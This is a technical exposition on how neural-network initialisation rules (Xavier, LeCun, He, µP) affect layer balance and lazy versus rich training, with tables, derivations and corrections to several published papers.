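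$$\text{LeCun: }\frac{N_{out}}{N_{hid}}-1,\qquad \text{He: }2\left(\frac{N_{out}}{N_{hid}}-1\right),\qquad \text{Xavier: }2\left(\frac{N_{out}}{N_{hid}+N_{out}}-\frac{N_{in}}{N_{in}+N_{hid}}\right).$$

All three are zero when the three layers have equal width. Otherwise they behave differently. The LeCun and He gaps ignore the number of inputs and vanish whenever the output layer is as wide as the hidden layer. The Xavier gap simplifies to

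$$\frac{2N_{hid}\,(N_{out}-N_{in})}{(N_{hid}+N_{out})(N_{hid}+N_{in})},$$

which vanishes whenever there are as many outputs as inputs, whatever the hidden width. For example, an autoencoder with 784 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 784 outputs has an expected gap of zero under Xavier, but 11.25 under LeCun and 22.5 under He.

A typical digit classifier has 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and ten outputs. Under Xavier, the input weights have variance $2/1784$ and the output weights $2/1010$, so the expected squared norms of each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are $784\times2/1784\approx0.879$ and $10\times2/1010\approx0.0198$. The table gives the same calculation for the other rules.

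| Rule | Squared input norm | Squared output norm | Gap δ | Input ÷ output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 0.879 | 0.0198 | −0.86 | 44 |
| LeCun | 1 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 100 |
| He, forward version | 2 | 0.02 | −1.98 | 100 |
| He, backward version | 1.568 | 2 | +0.43 | 0.78 |
| PyTorch default | 0.333 | 0.0033 | −0.33 | 100 |

Xavier gives the classifier a smaller mismatch than the LeCun and forward He rules, but its squared ratio of 44 is still far from balanced. The backward He rule brings the two norms close together and makes the neuron slightly upstream, but it does this with output weights ten times larger than the forward rule's, which lead to much larger initial outputs. If the inputs have variance 1, these outputs have a standard deviation of about 12.5, compared with 1.4 under the forward rule.

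Unequal learning rates can also remove the mismatch. The Xavier classifier would be balanced on average if the learning rate for its input weights were 44 times the rate for its output weights.

Whether a gap of −0.86 matters depends on how much the neurons grow. A typical neuron in the Xavier classifier starts with a contribution $m=\|a\|\,\|w\|$ of about 0.13. If training raised $m$ to 1, the conserved gap would leave squared norms of 1.52 and 0.66, a ratio of only 2.3. If $m$ stays near 0.13, the ratio stays near 44.

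In deeper networks, the mismatch is concentrated in the first and last hidden layers. With 784 inputs, five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and ten outputs, the Xavier gap is 0.12 in the first hidden layer, zero in the next three and −0.98 in the last. Departures from the rules can make the mismatch at the output much larger. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* initialised the first two fully connected layers of its image classifiers, with 4,096 neurons each, using a standard deviation of 0.01, and the last one, with 1,000 outputs, using 0.001. This was to keep the outputs from overflowing when the input images had large pixel values. A neuron in the last hidden layer therefore started with a squared input norm of about 0.41 and a squared output norm of about 0.001, a ratio of 410.

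### The effect of hidden width

Under Xavier, the ratio of a neuron's squared input norm to its squared output norm is

$$\frac{N_{in}}{N_{out}}\cdot\frac{N_{hid}+N_{out}}{N_{hid}+N_{in}},$$

which tends to $N_{in}/N_{out}$ as the hidden layer widens. The two norms therefore match in a wide network only if the numbers of inputs and outputs are similar. Under the LeCun and He rules the ratio is $N_{hid}/N_{out}$, which grows without limit.

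| Hidden neurons | Xavier gap | Xavier ratio | LeCun gap | LeCun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.59 | 9.8 | −0.90 | 10 |
| 1,000 | −0.86 | 44 | −0.99 | 100 |
| 10,000 | −0.14 | 73 | −0.999 | 1,000 |

As a Xavier network gets wider, a neuron's input and output weight norms both shrink. The difference between them shrinks too, but their ratio moves further from 1, so a small δ in a wide Xavier network reflects small weights rather than matching ones. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, treat the Xavier layers as equal in scale because they compare the standard deviations of single weights, which do become equal as width grows. With 784 inputs and one output, a neuron's squared input norm would still be about 784 times its squared output weight.

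Some of the general statements in the appendix of *From Lazy to Rich* need correcting on this point. It says that widening the hidden layer lowers the gap under every rule. Under Xavier, a classifier's gap is lowest when $N_{hid}=\sqrt{N_{in}N_{out}}$, about 89 neurons here, and rises towards zero beyond that. The appendix also lists limits for extreme network shapes, and most of its Xavier entries do not follow from its own formula. Writing $k$ for $N_{hid}/N_{in}$, the correct limits are:

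| Shape | Xavier gap from the formula | Printed value |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer as wide as hidden layer | $(k-1)/(k+1)$ | 0 |
| Very few outputs | $-2/(k+1)$ | 2 |
| Very many outputs | $2k/(k+1)$ | 2 |
| Very narrow hidden layer | 0 | $-2/(k+1)$ |
| Very wide hidden layer | 0 | 0 |

The second row matters most because the printed value has the wrong sign for ordinary classifiers, which would imply that they are upstream. For the LeCun rule, the text gives zero as the lowest possible gap, but the formula gives values down to −1, and the digit classifier's gap is −0.99.

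### Variation between neurons

The expected gap is an average, and each neuron draws its own weights. For a normal distribution, $w^2$ has variance $3\sigma^4-\sigma^4=2\sigma^4$. A sum of $N$ such squares has variance $2N\sigma^4$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}[\delta]=2N_{out}\sigma_2^4+2N_{in}\sigma_1^4.$$

Dominé and colleagues give each layer's contribution to the variance of a diagonal entry of the balance matrix as $4N\sigma^4$, but the preceding line of their derivation adds up to $2N\sigma^4$. Each off-diagonal entry has variance $N_{out}\sigma_2^4+N_{in}\sigma_1^4$, half that of a diagonal entry.

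For the digit classifier, the standard deviation of δ is 0.045 under Xavier, 0.051 under LeCun and 0.10 under He. These are all small compared with the gaps, so almost every neuron starts downstream. With a uniform distribution, the Keras default, the variance of $w^2$ is only $0.8\sigma^4$, which lowers the Xavier figure to 0.029.

The ratio of the norms varies much more than the gap, because the output norm is a sum of only ten squares. Under Xavier with normal weights, the ratio is between roughly 24 and 113 for 90% of neurons. The spread is even wider with a single output, where a neuron whose output weight is near zero starts with a very large ratio. The fixed starting lengths that Kunin and colleagues use in their experiments avoid this variation.

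When all layers have width $N$, the Xavier and LeCun rules coincide and the standard deviation of δ is $2/\sqrt N$. At $N=1{,}000$ that is 0.063, while the squared norms are about 1, so individual neurons are balanced to within several per cent. In a ReLU network, gradient flow conserves only the per-neuron gaps δ, so they are enough to determine how balanced the initialisation is.

### The whole balance matrix

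In a linear network, gradient flow conserves the entire matrix $W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top$, so balance depends on its off-diagonal entries as well as the diagonal entries for individual neurons. Dominé and colleagues argue that large random networks are λ-balanced. If all the widths grow in fixed proportion, the variance of every entry of this matrix goes to zero, and each entry converges to the corresponding entry of $\lambda I$. They conclude that assuming λ-balanced weights in models with more than 10,000 neurons per layer would be "a very close depiction to reality".

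The argument is right about each entry and wrong about the matrix. The number of entries grows as their size shrinks, and together the small errors have a large effect. The eigenvalues show this, because the mean squared distance of the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix from λ equals the sum of all squared deviations from $\lambda I$ divided by the number of rows. For the balance matrix this comes to about

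$$N_{hid}\left(N_{out}\sigma_2^4+N_{in}\sigma_1^4\right).$$

Under the LeCun rule it is $N_{out}/N_{hid}+N_{hid}/N_{in}$, which depends only on the proportions of the network and does not shrink as the network grows.

Dominé and colleagues illustrate their claim with a network of 160, 80 and 120 neurons, whose balance matrix looks like a multiple of the identity when plotted. Under the LeCun rule, λ is 0.5 and the off-diagonal entries have a standard deviation of 0.16, so the diagonal stands out. But the eigenvalues have a standard deviation of about 1.4 around 0.5, whereas in a λ-balanced network they would all equal 0.5.

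The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on large random matrices, gives the spread of the eigenvalues for each layer. The nonzero eigenvalues of $W_1W_1^\top$ fill the range from $\sigma_1^2(\sqrt{N_{in}}-\sqrt{N_{hid}})^2$ to $\sigma_1^2(\sqrt{N_{in}}+\sqrt{N_{hid}})^2$. When the widths are equal, this range runs from 0 to 4 around an average of 1. The eigenvalues of the other layer's matrix spread equally far, and because the two layers are independent, subtracting one matrix from the other does not cancel the spread. The eigenvalues of the difference range from about −3.3 to 3.3 for any large width, whereas exact balance would make them all zero.

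The digit classifier is further from the λ-balanced form. Its Xavier balance matrix has 1,000 eigenvalues, which average −0.86. Because $W_1W_1^\top$ has rank 784 and $W_2^\top W_2$ has rank 10, 784 of the eigenvalues are negative, ten are positive and 206 are exactly zero. The most negative are near −4. No initialisation could make this network λ-balanced at a negative λ, because it has more hidden neurons than inputs.

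The claim holds approximately when the hidden layer is much narrower than both its neighbours. With 100 hidden neurons between layers of 10,000, the eigenvalues of each layer's matrix lie within about 20% of their average. Few practical networks have this shape, so the exact solutions for λ-balanced networks do not apply directly to standard initialisations. The approximate theory of Tu and colleagues, which starts from independent random weights, is a better guide for wide linear networks.

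*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) also measures imbalance in linear networks on the whole matrix. It uses the nuclear norm, which for a symmetric matrix is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues, and extends its results to initialisations where this norm is small. For a Xavier network of width 1,000, the norm would be between 600 and 1,400, even though each neuron is nearly balanced.

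*Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) notes that random initialisation almost surely gives a nonzero balance matrix, and treats this as an advantage. In a test with 500 hidden neurons and a fixed step size, gradient descent converged faster from more unbalanced initialisations, and slowest from a balanced one that computed the same function. This result concerns only speed, and it agrees with the exact solutions, in which strongly unbalanced channels learn faster.

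### Making a random start balanced

Shrinking the weights is the simplest way to bring the whole balance matrix close to zero. Multiplying every weight by 0.1 multiplies every entry and eigenvalue of the matrix by 0.01, though the ratio between the norms of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights stays the same. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that normally distributed weights are more likely to be approximately balanced when their standard deviation is smaller. Its convergence guarantee also requires the initial function to satisfy a margin, and a larger margin requires larger weights, so shrinking the weights too far breaks this condition although it improves balance.

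Studies that need exact balance build it into the initial weights. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses random orthogonal matrices to correct the linear layers before training, and leaves the output layer unchanged. *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization* (2025) builds all the layers of a linear network from one matrix of normally distributed numbers and a set of random rotations. Each layer on its own looks like an ordinary random matrix, but the layers depend on each other, whereas under Xavier they are independent.

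## Where Xavier initialisation falls as networks grow very wide

As a two-layer ReLU network gets wider, Xavier initialisation takes it to the boundary between lazy and rich training, while the LeCun and He rules take it into the lazy regime. Luo and colleagues showed this with a phase diagram that maps training regimes by the overall and relative scales of the two layers' initial weights. Xavier reaches the boundary because its weights shrink fast enough as the width grows, and neither layer's weights become vanishingly small relative to the other's. At ordinary widths, however, the three rules are hard to tell apart.

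### Two coordinates

Luo and colleagues study a network with $m$ hidden ReLU neurons, one output and a fixed divisor $\alpha$:

$$f(x)=\frac1\alpha\sum_{k=1}^m a_k\,\sigma(w_k^\top x).$$

Each output weight starts as a random draw with standard deviation $\beta_1$, and each input weight as one with standard deviation $\beta_2$. In a ReLU network, dividing the output by $\alpha$ has the same effect as dividing the weights of both layers by $\sqrt\alpha$. Apart from the speed of training, only the product $\beta_1\beta_2/\alpha$ and the ratio $\beta_1/\beta_2$ therefore matter. The two coordinates describe how these change as the network widens:

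$$\frac{\beta_1\beta_2}{\alpha}\sim m^{-\gamma},\qquad \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}\sim m^{-\gamma'}.$$

A larger γ means that the overall scale shrinks faster with width. If γ′ is positive, the output weights shrink relative to the input weights as width grows, so wider networks start further downstream. If γ′ is negative, the opposite happens. If γ′ = 0, the ratio of output to input weights approaches a constant. This does not mean that each neuron is balanced, because that constant need not be 1 and the exponents do not account for the number of inputs.

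Luo and colleagues sort networks into regimes by the relative change of the input weights, which is the distance they move during training divided by their initial norm. As $m$ goes to infinity, this quantity can go to zero (the linear regime, which is lazy training), stay finite (the critical regime) or grow without limit (the condensed regime, which is strongly rich).

### Where the boundary lies

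We can roughly locate the boundary by supposing that the inputs and the target have size about 1. If every neuron's input weights move by a fraction $r$ of their size, each neuron's contribution to the output changes by about $r\beta_1\beta_2/\alpha$. If these changes all have the same sign, they add up to $r\,m\beta_1\beta_2/\alpha$, or $r\,m^{1-\gamma}$, so changing the output by 1 takes $r\approx m^{\gamma-1}$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, $r$ goes to zero as $m$ grows, and training is lazy whatever the relative scale.

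If γ is above 1, the initial weights are too small for this, and at least one layer has to grow by a large factor. The relative scale determines which. Take $\alpha=1$ and equal learning rates, and suppose that the input weights start much larger than the output weights. The output weights can then fit the target by growing to a size of about $1/(m\beta_2)$. By the conservation law, $\|w\|^2$ rises by as much as $a^2$ does, so the input weights change by a fraction of order

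$$\frac{a^2}{\|w\|^2}\approx\left(\frac{1}{m\beta_2^2}\right)^2=m^{2(\gamma-1-\gamma')}.$$

This goes to zero when γ′ is greater than γ − 1. When γ′ is smaller than γ − 1, the output weights would have to outgrow the input weights, and the conservation law then forces the input weights to grow as well.

For example, a network might have one input and 10,000 neurons, with the product of each neuron's weights starting at $10^{-6}$ (γ = 1.5). Each product must then reach $10^{-4}$ for the neurons to produce an output of 1 together.

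| Start | Output and input weight before | Output and input weight after | Growth of input weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream, γ′ = 1 | 0.00001 and 0.1 | 0.001 and 0.1 | 0.005% |
| Balanced, γ′ = 0 | 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.01 and 0.01 | tenfold |
| Upstream, γ′ = −1 | 0.1 and 0.00001 | 0.1 and 0.001 | a hundredfold |

Luo and colleagues proved two theorems that match this picture. With high probability over the random start, the relative change of the input weights goes to zero if γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1, and to infinity if γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1. The boundary between these regions is vertical at γ = 1 for γ′ ≤ 0, then slopes upwards from (1, 0) along γ′ = γ − 1.

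A strongly downstream initialisation can make training lazy however small the weights are, because the output weights do all the fitting. An upstream initialisation cannot do this, because its small input weights have to grow for the network to learn anything.

Luo and colleagues also tested the map with networks of increasing width, on synthetic data and MNIST. In the condensed regime, the input weights of the active neurons gathered around a few separate directions.

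### The standard rules on the map

For $d$ inputs and one output, the rules give the following positions.

| Scaling | Output weights $\beta_1$ | Input weights $\beta_2$ | Divisor $\alpha$ | (γ, γ′) | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | $\sqrt{1/m}$ | $\sqrt{1/d}$ | 1 | (½, ½) | lazy |
| He | $\sqrt{2/m}$ | $\sqrt{2/d}$ | 1 | (½, ½) | lazy |
| NTK | 1 | 1 | $\sqrt m$ | (½, 0) | lazy |
| Mean-field | 1 | 1 | $m$ | (1, 0) | boundary |
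| Xavier | $\sqrt{2/(m+1)}$ | $\sqrt{2/(m+d)}$ | 1 | (1, 0) | boundary |

Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant under NTK scaling. In mean-field scaling, the output is an average over the neurons, and theorists describe a very wide network by the distribution of its neurons' weights.

NTK and mean-field networks can start from exactly the same random weights, so that every neuron has the same gap δ in both and only the divisor differs. The NTK network still trains lazily and the mean-field network richly, so balance alone cannot determine the regime. The networks differ in overall scale once the divisor is absorbed into the weights: with 10,000 neurons, the equivalent weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 under NTK scaling and 0.01 under mean-field scaling.

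Xavier reaches (1, 0) because its product of standard deviations shrinks like $2/m$, whereas the LeCun product shrinks only like $1/\sqrt m$, and because its ratio $\beta_1/\beta_2$ tends to 1. The ratio tends to 1 because each layer's variance depends on the sum of its input and output counts, and the hidden width dominates both sums. Changing either the product or the ratio in these ways would make training lazy. A bounded ratio with a product that shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ gives NTK scaling. The LeCun ratio with a product that shrinks like $1/m$ would lie at (1, ½), where only the output weights learn.

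For ReLU, Xavier and mean-field scaling are nearly equivalent. Multiplying every weight by $\sqrt m$ and dividing the output by $m$ leaves the function unchanged, so a very wide Xavier network is a mean-field network whose weights start with a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$.

The two theorems do not cover the boundary itself. In Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks*, the same division of the map holds for a wide class of smooth activation functions, and Chen and colleagues conjecture that the relative change stays of order 1 on the boundary. They also place Xavier at (1, 0). (Their formula for its product has $d+1$ where $m+d$ should stand, which would put it at γ = ½, but the coordinates they list are correct.)

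### How slowly the difference appears

The positions on the map describe the infinite-width limit, and real networks can be far from it. The quantity $m\beta_1\beta_2$ separates γ < 1 from γ = 1, because the input weights need a relative change of roughly $1/(m\beta_1\beta_2)$. Under the LeCun rule it equals $\sqrt{m/d}$, which grows without limit as $m$ increases. Under Xavier it equals $2m/\sqrt{(m+1)(m+d)}$, which levels off at 2. The table gives both values for networks with 784 inputs and one output, along with Xavier's local exponents, which are the rates at which its product and ratio shrink at each width.

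| Hidden neurons | LeCun $m\beta_1\beta_2$ | Xavier $m\beta_1\beta_2$ | Local (γ, γ′) under Xavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.67 | (0.55, 0.44) |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.5 | (0.78, 0.22) |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 1.9 | (0.96, 0.04) |
| 1,000,000 | 36 | 2.0 | (1.00, 0.00) |

With 10,000 neurons, the Xavier and LeCun rules differ by less than a factor of two. Below about 2,350 neurons, three times the number of inputs, Xavier has the larger product and is lazier by this measure. Xavier behaves much like LeCun while the hidden layer is narrower than the input, and moves towards (1, 0) only when the hidden layer is several times wider. Widening the hidden layer from 10,000 to a million neurons makes the LeCun network ten times lazier but hardly changes the Xavier network.

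The absolute values mean little because they depend on the scale of the inputs and targets. With longer input vectors or smaller targets, the weights would need to move less, and every value in the column would shift. The map shows how a given network's behaviour changes as it gets wider, but it cannot classify a single network of 1,000 neurons.

The two rules also differ in the size of the initial output. If the inputs have variance 1, the initial output of the LeCun network has a standard deviation of about 0.71 at any width. Under Xavier it is about 0.38 with 10,000 neurons and 0.04 with a million.

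### Feature learning or a fixed kernel

Luo and colleagues let training run to the end and cover a single hidden layer. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, analysed fully connected networks of any depth, trained by SGD for a fixed number of steps as the width goes to infinity. They considered every parametrisation, meaning every way of scaling a multiplier on each layer, the variance of its trainable weights and the learning rate by powers of the width. They excluded parametrisations that make the activations or outputs grow without bound or leave the output unchanged throughout training.

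For the remaining parametrisations, Yang and Hu proved that the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both. Learning features here means that the activations of the last hidden layer change by an amount that does not vanish. A limit that learns features must also start with an output of zero. The proof assumes tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU. Yang and Hu point out that a linear network with only its first layer trained would be an exception, because it learns features while its kernel stays fixed. This network is the extreme form of the upstream linear neuron, whose input weights turned completely while its kernel stayed fixed.

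In a wide two-layer network with $m$ hidden neurons, one step of SGD can change the output while barely changing the features. Under NTK scaling, each neuron's output weight is about 1 and the network divides by $\sqrt m$, so a step moves the neuron's sum $w_k^\top x$ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$, or about 0.01 with 10,000 neurons. Each change reaches the output through another factor of $1/\sqrt m$. The resulting $m$ changes of order $1/m$ all push the output in the same direction, so they add up to a change of order 1. Under mean-field scaling, which divides by $m$ and uses a learning rate proportional to $m$, each neuron's sum moves by an amount of order 1, so the features change noticeably.

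The LeCun rule is a more extreme case. Its $m$ features have size about 1, so a step on the output weights with learning rate η moves the output by about $\eta m$. The learning rate can therefore be no larger than about $1/m$. At that rate, because the output weights have size $1/\sqrt m$, a step on the input weights moves each neuron's sum by about $m^{-3/2}$, which is one millionth for 10,000 neurons. Yang and Hu confirmed the limit on the learning rate with two-hidden-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, where the largest usable rate fell as $1/m$. They stress that their result concerns infinite width and does not contradict the feature learning seen in finite networks.

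### Maximal update parametrisation

Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parametrisation (µP), a scaling that avoids the problem. It lets every layer's update affect the activations as much as possible without making them blow up. With one hidden layer, µP is equivalent to mean-field scaling. They computed its infinite-width limit exactly on two tasks that depend on learned features: Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word, and few-shot image classification on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. On both tasks, the µP limit outperformed the fixed-kernel limit and finite-width networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they widened. On Word2Vec, the fixed-kernel vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while the µP vectors separated the cities from the states.

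*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives µP as a set of initial variances and SGD learning rates that share a base rate η.

| Layer | Initial variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | $1/d$ | $\eta m$ |
| Weights between hidden layers | $1/m$ | $\eta$ |
| Output weights | $1/m^2$ | $\eta/m$ |

Whether this is balanced depends on depth. With one hidden layer and one output, a neuron's input weights have an expected squared norm of 1, and its squared output weight is $1/m^2$ on average. For 1,000 neurons, the squares differ by a factor of a million. But with the learning rates counted, the network is balanced on average:

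$$E[\delta]=\eta m\cdot\frac1{m^2}-\frac{\eta}{m}\cdot1=0.$$

With ten outputs, the output term is ten times the input term at every width, so the network starts moderately upstream.

The result changes with two hidden layers. A neuron in the first has input weights with squared norm 1 and learning rate $\eta m$, and outgoing weights with squared norm 1 and learning rate $\eta$. Its expected gap is $\eta m-\eta$, and the outgoing term is $m$ times the incoming one. A neuron in the second has an expected gap of about $-\eta/m$, and its incoming term is $m$ times the outgoing one. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the first hidden layer therefore starts far upstream and the second far downstream, each by a factor of 1,000. Yet both the theorem and the experiments show that µP learns features. Feature learning at large width therefore does not require balance between neighbouring layers in deep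 networks.

Strong learning is possible despite the imbalance because nearly all of the hidden matrix's size comes from its random initial values. The entries start at about $1/\sqrt m$, and a training step changes them by only about $1/m$. When a neuron adds up its $m$ inputs, the contributions of the initial values partly cancel, but the changes are aligned with the activations, so their contributions add up to order 1, as large as the original signal.

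#### Xavier as a relative of µP

Yang and Hu's original version of µP gives every layer the same learning rate and trainable weights of variance $1/m$, but multiplies the first layer by $\sqrt m$ and the last by $1/\sqrt m$. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each neuron's sum), the factor $\sqrt m$ passes through every hidden layer unchanged and cancels against $1/\sqrt m$. This leaves a plain network whose weights all have variance of order $1/m$, trained at one learning rate. When the hidden layers are much wider than the input and output, this is Xavier initialisation up to constant factors, at any depth. Very wide Xavier networks of this kind should therefore learn features under SGD with a learning rate that does not depend on width.

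Yang and Hu are more critical of Xavier in a footnote, where they observe that the sums in the first hidden layer shrink to zero as the width grows, which leads to pathological behaviour in the limit. The two conclusions are compatible because the cancellation needs an activation function for which scaling the input scales the output. Tanh lacks this property and is almost linear near zero. In a wide two-layer tanh network under Xavier, the neurons' sums begin near zero and stay there for any fixed training time, so the network can compute only linear functions of its input until the weights have grown much larger. Bias terms also prevent the cancellation, because the factor $\sqrt m$ does not apply to them.

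Adam's steps do not shrink with the gradient, so µP needs different learning rates under Adam, with η for the input weights and η/m for all the others. For weights rescaled to Xavier's size, the steps become $\eta/\sqrt m$ in the first and last layers and $\eta/m$ between hidden layers. No single learning rate gives these steps in a network with two or more hidden layers.

Yang and colleagues attribute the failures of standard initialisation in wide networks essentially to an imbalance of learning rates between layers. In their test of a network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate under the LeCun rule shifted by about a factor of ten as the width rose from 256 to 8,192. Under µP it stayed the same, so engineers can tune a small model and copy the settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7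 billion, which outperformed the published GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model once.

### Condensation

To the right of the boundary, the input weights of different neurons converge on a few shared directions, which researchers call condensation. A wide network in this state computes much the same function as a narrow one. For example, two ReLU neurons whose input weights point the same way can merge into one without changing the output.

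Chen and colleagues worked out how this begins for smooth activation functions that resemble a straight line near zero, such as tanh. While the weights are tiny, the errors stay close to the targets. Let $z$ be the average of $y_ix_i$ over the training examples, and let $p$ be the component of a neuron's input weights along $z$. The equations for the neuron then reduce to $\dot a=\|z\|\,p$ and $\dot p=\|z\|\,a$, with the solution

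$$p(t)=p(0)\cosh(\|z\|t)+a(0)\sinh(\|z\|t).$$

The part of $w$ perpendicular to $z$ does not change, so every neuron turns towards $z$ or $-z$ as $p$ grows.

The relative scale determines how long this takes. Suppose $\|z\|=1$, the input weights start 45° away from $z$, and $a$ is positive. At any sufficiently small overall scale, the component along $z$ becomes ten times the rest at $t\approx0.06$ if the output weight is 100 times as large as the norm of the input weights, at $t\approx2.1$ if the two are equal, and at $t\approx3.0$ if the output weight is 100 times smaller. As in the linear network, an upstream neuron turns fastest, while a downstream neuron turns slowly until its output weight has grown.

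Chen and colleagues found that, in the limit of infinite width, the time to condensation shrinks as a power of $m$ when γ′ is negative. When γ′ is zero or positive, their lower bound on this time grows with $\log m$. They checked both predictions on tanh networks with 50,000 to 1.6 million hidden neurons. As predicted, the measured time rose linearly with $\log m$ at γ′ = 0 and fell as a power of $m$ at γ′ = −0.4.

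Neurons in a ReLU network can align with more than one pair of directions, because each neuron responds only to the inputs that switch it on. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, fitted a one-dimensional function made of four ReLU pieces with 100 hidden neurons, starting from weights with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The neurons first aligned with a few directions, and the number of directions rose as training continued and the fit improved. Neurons that were off for every input did not change.

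The same overview reports condensation in larger models. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the last convolutional layer condensed clearly but the first did not. Dropout made tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer condense even when their initial weights were of ordinary size, and they reached a good fit sooner than networks with small initial weights. Xu and colleagues also cite Boursier and Flammarion's example of early condensation harming the final fit in networks whose output weights start at least as large as their input weights.

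In one set of experiments, a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, was trained on 14 of the 16 combinations of four simple arithmetic operations. When its initial weights were made smaller, it went from memorising the examples to solving the two combinations it had never seen, and its neurons condensed more. These experiments show only a correlation between condensation and this ability, because smaller weights changed both.

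Xu and colleagues propose that software libraries let users set the scaling exponent, as they do the learning rate. The exponent γ gives a single layer's weights a standard deviation of $m^{-\gamma}$, where $m$ is the layer's number of inputs or the average of its numbers of inputs and outputs. They assign an exponent of ½ to both Xavier and He initialisation, but the two rules lie in different regimes on the map of Luo and colleagues, because the first layer's number of inputs stays fixed while the hidden layer widens. Changing the exponent in all layers together mainly moves a network along the map's axis of overall scale.

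In *Empirical Phase Diagram for Three-layer Neural Networks with Infinite Width*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) again reduced the common initialisations to two independent quantities, this time for three-layer ReLU networks. In experiments on synthetic and real data, they found that each layer's dynamics divide into a linear and a condensed regime. Their diagram is empirical, whereas the two-layer boundary has been proved.

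## Why ReLU networks can learn features faster from an unbalanced start

In a linear network with one output, an upstream start turns the input weights quickly but leaves the NTK almost fixed, so training is lazy. In a ReLU network, turning the input weights also changes which inputs activate each neuron, and this changes the NTK. Kunin and colleagues showed that a ReLU network can therefore learn features faster from an upstream start than from a balanced one. A downstream start is still lazy if the network has enough neurons.

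### The size and direction of a ReLU neuron

Let $c_{ki}$ be 1 if neuron $k$ is on for input $x_i$ and 0 if it is off. With learning rates of 1, gradient flow moves the neuron's weights according to

$$\dot w_k=a_k s_k,\qquad \dot a_k=w_k^\top s_k,\qquad s_k=\sum_i c_{ki}\,(y_i-f(x_i))\,x_i.$$

In a linear network, every neuron receives the same signal $s$. A ReLU neuron receives a signal only from the inputs that activate it, so different neurons can move towards different targets.

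The neuron's contribution is $\beta_k=a_kw_k$, which splits into a size $\mu_k=a_k\|w_k\|$, with the sign of $a_k$, and a direction $u_k=w_k/\|w_k\|$. The direction determines the half of the input space where the neuron is on, and the size determines the slope of its output there. The part of $s_k$ along $u_k$ changes the size, and the part at right angles to $u_k$ turns the neuron:

$$\dot\mu_k=\sqrt{\delta_k^2+4\mu_k^2}\;\,u_k^\top s_k,\qquad \dot u_k=\frac{\sqrt{\delta_k^2+4\mu_k^2}+\delta_k}{2\mu_k}\,\left(I-u_ku_k^\top\right)s_k.$$

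The factor in the second equation equals $a_k/\|w_k\|$, as in the linear neuron. The table shows how both factors depend on δ.

| δ | Turning factor, μ = 0.01 | Turning factor, μ = 0.001 | Size factor, μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.0 |

### Downstream, balanced and upstream starts

When δ is large and negative, the neurons hardly change direction, so their activation patterns stay fixed. The matrix $M_k=a_k^2I+w_kw_k^\top$ also stays fixed, close to $|\delta_k|\,u_ku_k^\top$. Only the neurons' sizes change, so the network fits the data by reweighting the features it started with. If those features cannot fit the data, training enters the delayed rich regime.

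When δ is zero, a ReLU neuron with small initial weights first changes direction and then fits the data, as a linear neuron does. In this case, both $M_k$ and the activation patterns change.

When $\delta_k$ is large and positive, $M_k$ stays close to $\delta_kI$, and the neuron turns at a speed of about $\delta_k/\mu_k$. Shrinking the initial size by a factor of ten makes the neuron turn ten times faster. The weights hardly move during this phase because the input weight vector is so short.

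When a neuron is already close to alignment and its signal keeps the same direction, the remaining angle shrinks in proportion to $\mu^{-p}$, where $\mu$ is the neuron's size and $p=a^2/(a^2+\|w\|^2)$. If the neuron's size grows a hundredfold, the angle shrinks by a factor of about 100 from an upstream start and 10 from a balanced one, but barely shrinks from a strongly downstream start.

### How the kernel changes while M stays fixed

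The linear argument for lazy training is that a constant $M$ implies a constant NTK. For a ReLU network, the NTK between two training inputs is

$$K_{ij}=\sum_k c_{ki}\,c_{kj}\;x_i^\top M_k\,x_j.$$

If every neuron has the same large positive δ, the neural tangent kernel for inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ is approximately $\delta\,x_i^\top x_j$ times the number of neurons that are on for both inputs. In a linear network, every neuron counts for every pair of inputs, so the kernel stays approximately constant. In a ReLU network, the number changes as the neurons' weight vectors turn, so the kernel changes even though every $M_k$ stays the same.

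In a small example, two inputs of length 1 lie 120° apart and have targets 1 and −1. Two ReLU neurons start with identical input weights that point halfway between the inputs, so both neurons are active for both inputs. Their output weights are opposite, so the initial output is zero. The starts below differ only in how they split each neuron's size of 0.01 between its input and output weights.

| Start | Output weights | Length of input weights | Time to reach half the target | Activations that flip | Distance each neuron's weights move | Kernel distance |
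|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | ±10 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 2 of 4 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Balanced | ±0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2 of 4 | 1.3 | 0.02 |
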